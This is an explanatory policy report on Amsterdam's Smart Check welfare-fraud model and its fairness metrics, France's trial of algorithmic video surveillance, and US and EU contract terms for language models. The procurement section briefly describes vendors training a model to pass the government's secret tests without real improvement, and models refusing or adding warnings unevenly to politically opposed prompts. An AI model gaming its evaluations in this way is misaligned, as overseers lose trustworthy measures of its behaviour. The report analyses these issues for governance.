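Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the first model's results to compare four definitions of fairness. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, of whom 137 did not need investigating. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, of whom 177 did not. Each definition requires a different rate to be equal for both groups:

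| Definition | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

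The model's false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that flags against them were more often wrong. The other three rates were worse for non-Dutch applicants. No adjustment could have made all four rates equal, for the same mathematical reason that PATTERN could not satisfy every test when reoffending rates differed.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations cause harm, and that each group should bear that harm in proportion to its size. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on how efficiently the model selected cases.

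The choice is defensible, but it can hide unequal treatment of applicants who did not need investigating. In these figures, there were about 530 such applicants per 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137, the two groups would have been equal on its measure. Yet a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, against 26 percent for a Dutch one. Someone who cares most about how the city treats an individual honest applicant would have chosen to compare these percentages, the false positive rates, instead.

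### Correcting the bias

On the city's measure, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few governments do before they introduce a model, and found that the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

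The team corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to cases that had deserved investigation if the person had a Western nationality, and less if the person had a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between faulty applications and circumstances common among non-Western applicants.

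In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had widened, as had the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had tried to correct only for nationality.

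Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. These biases would be hard to detect because tests on smaller and smaller groups soon have too few cases.

### The live test

Before the pilot, the city chose two main criteria for Smart Check. It had to treat applicants without bias and find faulty applications better than caseworkers did. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, also lists fewer false positives and a more transparent process as goals. Neither set of goals includes a figure for the minimum improvement or the maximum acceptable gap between groups.

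The pilot ran between April and August 2023, by the city's account, and scored nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at identifying those who needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22 percent more often than men.

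The reversal may be due to chance. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 82 women and 67 men. That is 22 percent more women than men, but even an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The real numbers may have been different, but a sample of this size can easily be too small to show whether a model is biased. The website openresearch.amsterdam calls the city's bias analysis inconclusive.

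The same page also contradicts the journalists on performance, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The disagreement may come from how the model was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a plan for a human to review each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, which ruled out a direct comparison. If so, the city could compare Smart Check only with caseworkers' results on earlier applications, and a change in who was applying could have made either method look better.

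Lighthouse attributes the extra flags to the 0.56 cut point being too low. The model was trained on files in which faulty applications were common, then used on a population in which they were much rarer. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut point. Lighthouse found the change in bias harder to explain.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He had required certainty that the model would not discriminate unintentionally. No test on 1,600 applications could have shown that the model met this requirement. The team asked for about another year. In April 2024 the city council backed the alderman's decision. The city estimated that it had spent around €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

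Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept because returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### An objection to the aim

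Officials first presented Smart Check in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the committee replied that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights "and should be discontinued". It objected to using age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that processing everyone's personal data to find fraud was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

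Officials responded by removing age and other variables that might discriminate, cutting the number of inputs, and taking more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They also consulted the city's privacy bodies and Deloitte, all of which approved, and drew on a framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that anything would have persuaded the council. He told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and that its members were afraid of another scandal.

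Officials also argued, more convincingly, that Smart Check looked for mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3 percent figure understated what it might find. Catching an honest mistake early can save someone from a debt later. The city was going to investigate some applicants with or without the model. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city wanted to check only the people it thought needed checking. If a model could identify those people with fewer needless home visits, refusing to use it would also hurt people on benefits.

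But this argument takes as given the existing level of suspicion, which the council disputed. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory too and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and with the constant demand for paperwork. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but had not applied. Such a model could use much of the same data and would also need a target variable and a fairness test, but its errors would affect people very differently.

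The pilot could compare Smart Check with caseworkers, but it could not establish how much investigation was justified. Elected councillors could have debated that, but they learned of the project only in March 2023, when the city had been working on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was being informed, not asked to vote. Bodaar later said that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Participation Council no longer exists because the city council repealed the ordinance behind it (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024).

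## France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance and its end date

Article 10 of France's law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed police and transport operators to trial AI analysis of live camera images at large events until 31 March 2025. Parliament set this end date in advance, whereas Amsterdam's alderman could stop the Smart Check pilot whenever he judged that it had failed. The French trial lapsed on schedule, although both houses had backed an extension, and a new law revived it a year later.

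### What Article 10 allowed

The Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), sets out the article's terms. The only permitted purpose was securing sporting, recreational or cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The software could analyse images from the venues, their surroundings and the transport serving them. It could detect only situations listed beforehand by decree, and only in real time, so police could not use it to search old recordings for a suspect.

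The article banned facial recognition and any other use of biometric data. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use, for a month at most.

These limits affected police work during the Games. When something damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row, the Paris police considered using the software to detect anyone approaching. They decided against it because protecting cables did not strictly fit the law's purpose and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers watched the footage themselves and found that a marten had caused the damage.

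The Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect, upheld the article with a reservation, according to the press release on the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). Under the article, a prefect "may" end an authorisation once the reasons for it have gone, and the Council read this as "must". It also relied on people's right to challenge an authorisation in court, but that right could be hard to use. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, cites a warning from the Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, that some orders came too late for a judge to suspend them. The order for the Paris police was dated 25 July 2024 and applied from the next day.

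The end date mattered because using such software on public streets is illegal without a specific law. According to CNIL (2024), the data protection authority, a town may not use it even to spot illegal dumping. Operators therefore had to stop using it when Article 10 expired. By contrast, the prison scoring system kept running after the First Step Act's reporting duty expired.

### From security to eight events

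A decree of 28 August 2023 specified eight things for the software to detect to help secure events: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in a forbidden area, someone on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding, and fires. The list drew on a risk analysis by the Olympic intelligence centre and 25 public and private bodies.

All eight events are proxies for danger, and some are weak ones. The national railway, SNCF, cordons off an average of 14,000 abandoned objects a year, and presumably almost all of them are harmless.

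Operators then had to choose, for each camera, which part of the picture to watch and what would trigger an alert. For overcrowding, a typical setting was more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. Operators chose strict settings partly to reduce false alarms for their staff, so a low false-alarm rate can reflect the settings as much as the software.

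### One national contract

The interior ministry launched a single national tender in August 2023 and chose suppliers by December. Bidders' systems had to detect intrusions, crowd movements and overcrowding. Detecting abandoned objects, weapons, falls and fires was optional.

The national testing laboratory tried five products on footage that the ministry had made for the tests. Technical quality counted for 60 percent of the final mark and price for 40 percent. Detection performance in the tests made up a little over a third of the technical mark, or about 22 percent of the total, so price counted almost twice as much as detection. Article 10 required a test phase in realistic conditions and a validation report, but the Comité d'évaluation, in its account of the article and the tender, mentions no minimum accuracy below which a product would clearly have failed.

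The ministry divided the contract into three regional lots and one for public transport. To let the trial compare products, it barred any company from coming first in more than one region. Wintics won the Paris region and public transport, Videtics the south-east and ChapsVision the rest of the country. But Cannes was the only local authority that took part, so nobody used ChapsVision. Cannes used Videtics, and the Paris police, SNCF and RATP used Wintics. By 6 January 2025 the ministry had committed about €886,000.

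The ministry also ruled out drones, although the law allowed them, and software that keeps learning while in use. The settings and the staff's skill could improve with practice, but the software improved only if the supplier retrained it.

### What the software detected

Between April and December 2024, operators used the software at 33 events: 14 for the Paris police, eight for RATP, seven for SNCF and four for Cannes. At its largest, the trial covered about 800 cameras in about 70 places.

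The table gives the main results. The police figures come from the Paralympics, RATP's from the Olympics, and SNCF's from six events over 56 days.

| Event | Results | Committee's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | SNCF: 660 correct alerts, 233 false; RATP: 1,222 correct, 324 false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Wrong direction | Police: 21 alerts, none false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Overcrowding | Police: 401 alerts, 42 false; RATP: 305 correct, 41 false | Broadly satisfactory |
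| Crowd movement | Police: 2 alerts, none false; RATP: no alerts | Satisfactory in one passage, uncertain in another |
| Abandoned object | SNCF: 206 correct, 423 false; RATP: 42 correct, 151 false | Uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes only; many false alerts | Uneven, but improving |
| Fire | Police: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground | Police dropped it after initial tests; Cannes also tried it | Very unsatisfactory |

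Many errors had simple causes. Camera images are two-dimensional, so a passenger standing on a platform could appear to be on the track. The software flagged benches, cleaning machines, puddles and sometimes people sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. In Cannes it mistook outstretched arms for weapons and the pavement for a fallen person.

A correct alert could also be useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 102 were correct. Of those, 81 concerned cleaning or maintenance equipment, leaving 21 that were worth checking.

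The system performed worst at the Cannes film festival in May 2024, where it raised 37,194 alarms over 13 days. That was about two a minute, day and night, for the one officer on duty. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. The town got better results that autumn and winter, after it chose its cameras more carefully and raised the alert thresholds. At the Christmas market, the software detected the rifles of patrolling soldiers and a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

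All these figures describe alerts, and hardly anyone counted the incidents the software missed. By contrast, ShotSpotter's contract in New York provided for counting missed shootings but not false alarms. The committee repeatedly asked operators to check samples of footage, but only some did, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to stage incidents, for instance by leaving a bag or walking into a closed area. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic venue east of Paris, the software detected two police patrols in a closed area. No one checked whether it had missed others until the committee asked, and the check found that it had not.

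The timetable contributed to these gaps. The committee had an independent chair, a group of independent members and a group from the services using the software. The minister did not formally appoint them until June 2024, and the committee settled its list of indicators on 25 July, the day before the Games opened and three months after the first operational use. The Paris police kept no performance statistics for the Olympics.

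### Whether events became safer

Few alerts led police or staff to respond in person. The committee counted one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, nearly all for intrusions. RATP referred 62 cases to its security control room, and a few led staff to intervene. In Cannes, officers went to inspect a katana after an alert.

The Olympics were a poor test of the software's usefulness because so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers were present that they usually saw a problem first. Of RATP's 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, staff passed 14 to the control room. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where patrols could not cover a large uninhabited area but could reach it quickly.

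Counting interventions leaves out some of the benefit. Staff can rule out a danger on screen, and RATP changed its security arrangements after learning that people were crossing its tracks in places it had not known about. The committee called the software's operational value "limited but real". That is a fair judgement of its use as an aid to camera operators, but the trial could not show whether it prevents attacks or crowd disasters, which are so rare that 33 events would provide little evidence even if operators had measured everything well.

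### The extension and the Constitutional Council

Article 10 required the government to give Parliament the evaluation three months before the trial ended. The committee ran slightly late and was still visiting sites on 6 January 2025. It declined to recommend ending the trial, extending it or making the power permanent, because it regarded the choice as political.

By the spring, the government had already secured an amendment to a transport security bill that would extend the trial until 2027, as the deputy Mickaël Bouloux reminded the interior minister in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports* (2025) records that the lower house gave the bill its final vote on 18 March 2025. The Constitutional Council was still examining the bill when the trial expired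 on 31 March.

On 24 April the Council struck out the extension. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, the Council found that the amendment had no link, even indirect, to the original bill. The French constitution requires such a link so that governments and members of Parliament cannot slip unrelated measures into a bill. The Council did not rule on whether the surveillance was effective or justified, so Parliament could pass the same extension again in a related bill.

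The law for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps set a new end date for the trial of 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games begin. In May 2025 the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, had complained that the impact study for the bill as a whole did not say enough about how the special measures for the 2024 Games had worked. Parliament passed the bill on 5 February 2026, as the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026) records, and it became law on 20 March.

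A second government bill, on public order, soon proposed to move the date again. According to an opposition amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the bill's Article 19 would have prolonged the trial to 31 December 2030 and extended it beyond events to buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to safety. The upper house debated the article on 20 May 2026. In June a committee of the lower house deleted it by adopting *Amendement n°CL318*, in which Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) cited the evaluation. In July the government proposed to restore the article.

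The bill appears to have become law under the number 2026-798, but it is unclear whether Article 19 survived. As of the end of 2026, the trial is authorised until at least 31 December 2027 for exposed events, and possibly until the end of 2030 in a wider range of places. The trial as revived in March still excluded facial recognition. In a December 2025 debate in the Assemblée nationale (2025), opponents said that some towns were already using algorithmic video surveillance software illegally.

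### Too short, or already decided?

Supporters of renewal argue that the first trial was too short to be conclusive. The Sénat's February 2025 report *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*, whose subtitle calls for extra time after the Games, found the results too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the technology. The evaluation supports part of this argument. The committee had about nine months, most of which operators spent learning to set up the software, and performance in Cannes improved with practice. But a member's bill in the Assemblée nationale goes beyond the evidence by asserting that the trial succeeded and demonstrated the technology's effectiveness.

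Critics think the trial was a way of introducing the technology permanently. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called it a "pseudo-experiment" in April 2023, a year before anyone used the software at an event. The Paris police prefect, an important user of the software, also reached his verdict before the results. On 25 September 2024, while tests were still running, he told a parliamentary committee that he strongly favoured renewal and would push for it.

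Parliament's final vote on the first extension came about two months after the evaluation, so the dates do not show that it decided before seeing the results. Asking for more time after an inconclusive trial was also not unreasonable. But more time alone would not fill the main gap in the evidence, because operators could already have staged incidents in 2024 and checked whether the software missed them. Without a minimum standard, supporters could also respond to any disappointing result by requesting another extension.

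The critics' reading fits the 2026 bill better. Senators debated an extension to 2030 only two months after the trial legally restarted, too soon for a second round to have produced much evidence. The government's July amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would also have changed 2027 to 2030 in the paragraph on evaluation, apparently delaying the next report by three years.

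## Contract terms for language models in the United States and the European Union

France's Article 10 limited the camera software to eight events that the government had listed in advance. An agency that buys a large language model can't list all its uses in advance. Staff may use the same model to summarise reports, draft letters and check computer code, and they will later find uses that nobody foresaw when the agency signed the contract. US federal contracts have therefore begun to specify how a model should behave whatever the task. It should answer factual questions truthfully and, in most versions of the text, stay politically neutral. In the European Union, a supplier's duties depend mainly on what the system is for.

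### Five versions of the US text

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, means that it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), a phrase from the order quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

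The order binds only agencies, so the terms that bind vendors have to be in contracts. On 11 December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for these terms in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). OMB told agencies to put the two principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also add the principles to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum supplements M-25-22, OMB's general guidance of April 2025 on buying AI, which lets agencies ask vendors for new disclosures when the vendors add AI features to a product already under contract.

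The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many other agencies buy through, then drafted a standard clause, 552.239-7001. The March 2026 draft was titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). A second draft followed on 17 June, and GSA released the final clause at the end of September. The clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA issued it as a class deviation, which departs from the agency's own procurement regulation for a whole category of contracts. The deviation will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

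The wording on accuracy and neutrality changed at almost every step:

| Text | Accuracy | Neutrality | Strength of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Models "shall be truthful" on factual questions | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Agencies may buy only models that comply |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Same as the order | Same, without the DEI example | Agencies must put the principles into contracts |
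| GSA draft, March 2026 | The system "must be truthful" | DEI example restored | Contractor makes "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Same priorities as the order | DEI example removed; lists ways of embedding bias, such as fine-tuning | Contractor must "ensure" compliance |
| Final clause, October 2026 | "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | No duty to be neutral | Contractor uses "reasonable efforts" |

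The March draft banned deliberate partisan judgments in the system's output but omitted the order's exception for judgments the user had asked for, which made it stricter on this point than the order it implemented. Under a literal reading, the contractor could have been in breach if the system wrote a partisan speech at a speechwriter's request.

The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the June draft dropped the DEI example but was otherwise tougher. The draft removed the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor could no longer defend itself by citing the model supplier's normal practices. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the draft's list of forbidden methods, which ranged from the choice of training data to system prompts, the standing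 instructions a model receives before a user's question.

### What "reasonable efforts" means

A duty to make efforts concerns the contractor's conduct. Suppose a model gives a civil servant 2019 as the year a rule took effect, when the correct year is 2021. Under the June draft, the agency could have cited the wrong answer as evidence of a breach. Under the final clause, it would have to show that the contractor had done less than could reasonably be expected, for instance by ignoring a fault that users had repeatedly reported.

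This standard is more realistic, since no developer can yet stop a language model from ever stating something false, but it is also much harder to enforce. The sentence that creates the duty gives no error rate, so two contractors whose models are wrong 2 percent and 20 percent of the time could both argue that they had tried.

The sentence also requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, but many federal contractors are resellers or software integrators that did none of the designing or training. M-26-04 acknowledges that an agency buying through a third party depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. For these contractors, the duty in the final clause to make "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors may be more useful. Lawyers often treat "best efforts" as more demanding than "reasonable efforts", although some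 US courts see little difference.

Agencies can add firmer requirements. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, calls for each solicitation to state the intended use and its boundaries and set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance. The letter leaves the thresholds to be decided for each purchase, which makes sense because errors matter less in a tool for drafting newsletters than in one for checking reactor manuals.

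### Testing and suspension

The final clause gives the government the right to run automated tests of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and any other factor it chooses. The technology writer Law Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this right covers the system as the vendor has set it up for government users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for testing it. The setup matters because filters, system prompts and connected databases can make the same model behave quite differently in two products.

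The March draft did not require the government to reveal its test questions or methods. The June draft would have required the government to reveal them only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor.

Secrecy is useful because a vendor that knew the government's questions could train a model to answer them well without improving it in general, much as Dorsett's lessons in Texarkana included questions from the test. But the vendor needs to know what the tests measure to understand what it has promised. The government could publish the topics and the scoring method and keep only the questions secret, as exam boards do.

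The government can also stop using a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problem. An agency that dislikes a model's answers therefore no longer needs to identify a fault before it stops using the model. GSA strengthened its remedy in the same revision that weakened the vendor's duty.

If an agency ends a contract for cause, the final clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order's value. The June draft had left the percentage to the contracting officer.

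### Notice when the model changes

A developer can replace a language model overnight, whereas IBM's call centres in Indiana changed slowly enough for state officials to follow the changes. The new version may do worse on the agency's work even if it does better on public benchmarks. The final clause imposes two duties to address this risk.

The first is a notice, due within seven calendar days after the contractor identifies a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. If a contractor updates a model on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that its answers have become less accurate, it has until 27 March to tell the agency. By then, agency staff may have relied on the worse version for almost four weeks. A contractor that never tests for a decline may never identify one, so the duty works poorly unless the agency also runs its own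 tests.

The contractor's second duty is to make reasonable efforts, before withdrawing a model, to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the withdrawal, the contractor only has to notify the agency within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access as soon as it can. Commercial notice periods are short. Law Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November.

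The clause also requires a record of the steps that an AI agent takes, such as which documents it retrieved and which model handled the request, to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. The record is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but an auditor could still use it to find out whether a wrong answer came from an outdated document or from the model.

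### The objections, and what GSA changed

Vendors mostly argued that they could not deliver what the drafts required. BSA, which represents software companies, said the principles were infeasible to implement. It wanted GSA to exempt most companies that only provide a model as a service, because they would probably be unable to comply. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major concerns, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

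Civil liberties groups, which unlike companies have no commercial interest in lighter duties, also opposed the neutrality requirement. EPIC (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn jointly called the principles ill-defined and asked GSA to remove them.

GSA largely did so, removing most references to the principles. In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, as saying the changes showed how "unworkable" the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term. GSA also adopted a test close to hers for deciding when records of the government's AI use reveal enough about its work to need protection. Nvidia had argued that obligations "should follow the data", and the final clause now passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. It also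 exempts fully open models from the requirement to pass down rules on foreign control.

GSA had already removed one of the most contested terms in June. The March draft would have given the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the licence to a dispute with the Pentagon in which Anthropic had objected to a similar condition. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and GSA had removed the company from its contract programmes.

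The ban on refusals would have affected safety as well as politics. A developer's usage policy may be the only written rule that stops a general-purpose model from helping with a dangerous but lawful request. If a contract specifies behaviour because nobody can list the uses in advance, removing the developer's limits without replacing them leaves those uses largely unconstrained.

### Who decides whether an answer is neutral?

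The agency decides, at least initially, whether a model complies. It chooses and runs the tests, and it can suspend the model. A contractor that disagrees can take a contract dispute to a board or court, but the judges would have little text to apply. The final clause permits tests for "unsolicited ideological content", but GSA deleted most of the language defining neutrality. The contractor must still supply documents on request about how it tests for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", which the clause no longer lists.

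M-26-04 mentions one testing method, the prompt pair. A tester writes two requests that differ only in political direction, such as one for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage and one for a speech against it, and compares the results. A model treats the two sides differently if it writes the first speech but refuses the second, or if it adds warnings to only one of them.

This test works well for questions of value, but it can give the wrong result for questions of fact, where treating two claims equally may be inaccurate. If one prompt asks for evidence that a vaccine is safe and the other for evidence that it is dangerous, a model that follows the truth-seeking principle should not write two equally confident essays. Somebody therefore has to sort topics into matters of fact and matters of opinion before the test begins, and that sorting is politically disputed on subjects such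 as the causes of crime or the effects of immigration.

The memorandum tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for bias test results and details of the system prompts. The memorandum doesn't provide a list of topics or a pass mark. Large developers already publish most of the requested documentation. It shows what a developer intended, but an agency that relies on it would be judging the model's behaviour from the vendor's own documents.

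Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but told Will that she did not know what unsolicited ideological content meant. She worried that officials could declare some content ideological and refuse to work with a company because of it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording leaves less room for political use than the drafts did, though even the duty to prioritise "objectivity" leaves some. Their concern applies whichever party is in power, because a later administration could use the same clause to test for the opposite fault.

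Secrecy makes this harder to check, as it did with SyRI. An outside panel whose members hold different political views could review the government's neutrality tests in confidence. The panel could detect a test that only one side would consider fair, though it would not make neutrality objective.

### The Pentagon's templates and the two-year limit

The Pentagon kept the language that GSA had cut. On 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders guidance on applying both principles. According to Harper, Tenaglia called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and attached three templates. One helps the office requesting the AI choose how much information to demand, another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third provides contract wording. Military departments can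 adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

A vendor could therefore promise ideological neutrality to the Army but only reasonable efforts at accuracy to a civilian agency using the same model. The difference may be smaller in practice because the executive order still applies to civilian agencies, which can also add their own terms, as the Department of Energy has done.

M-26-04 will lapse on 11 December 2027, two years after Vought issued it, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Its sunset provision does not require anyone to evaluate the policy first, whereas the French government had to report to Parliament before the video surveillance trial ended. The memorandum's expiry would not end the related measures. The executive order has no end date, the Department of Energy's letter stays in force until the department cancels or replaces it, and GSA's clause does not depend on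 the memorandum. Existing contracts would keep their terms, but agencies would lose the instruction to seek such terms in new contracts and the guidance on how much information to request.

### The European approach: start with the purpose

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its main duties on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documents, advertisements and sales statements all define this purpose. Counting the marketing material makes it harder for a company to sell a product for one use and disclaim that use in the manual.

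The EU AI Act classifies some systems as "high-risk" because of their purpose. These include systems that decide on admission to schools or evaluate learning outcomes, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce and reclaim them, and systems that help judges research the law and apply it to facts. Several of the older cases involved systems with purposes like these. But the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's fixed formula.

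The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and check the data behind it for biases that could lead to discrimination. The US order, by contrast, targets political slant. Under the Act, the provider must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare that level, with the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum, so the provider chooses the accuracy figure by which buyers will judge its product. A metric can leave out a lot, as New York's contract with ShotSpotter shows.

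A general-purpose language model is hard to fit into this scheme because its developer may not intend any particular use. The Act places separate documentation duties on developers of such models. It also treats anyone who gives a general system a high-risk purpose as its provider. A welfare office that bought an ordinary chatbot and used it to assess claims could therefore become responsible for risk management, records and accuracy figures, even though it had never trained a model.

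The high-risk duties for these uses are not yet in force. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027, nine days before the US memorandum lapses.

Public buyers can ask for much of this protection earlier by contract. In March 2025 a network of public buyers convened by the Commission published updated model contractual clauses for AI, developed from terms Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for its own algorithm purchases. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both are voluntary, and a buyer attaches them to an ordinary contract because they do not cover matters such as price and liability. The parties describe the system and its intended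 purpose in an annex, so the buyer has to decide what the system is for before signing.

M-26-04 lets agencies ask whether a vendor has modified a model to comply with a foreign government's regulation, and the June draft would have required contractors to disclose this within 30 days of an award. Under that draft, a company that adjusted its model for the EU's AI Act might have had to report the change to its American customers.

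### A chatbot for benefit claimants

Suppose a welfare agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer claimants' questions. A woman who works irregular shifts asks whether she can claim for the weeks when she had no work. The chatbot divides her annual earnings by 52 and answers that she earns too much, so she doesn't apply. The answer is wrong for the same reason Robodebt's debts were wrong, but here the agency has made no decision, so she receives no notice and has nothing to appeal.

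| | GSA clause | AI Act, if high-risk | AI Act, if not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reasonable efforts | Appropriate level, with declared metrics | No specific duty for the chatbot |
| Testing | The agency may run its own tests | The provider assesses its own compliance before sale | None required |
| A harmful update | Notice within seven days of identifying it | New assessment if the modification is substantial | No specific duty |

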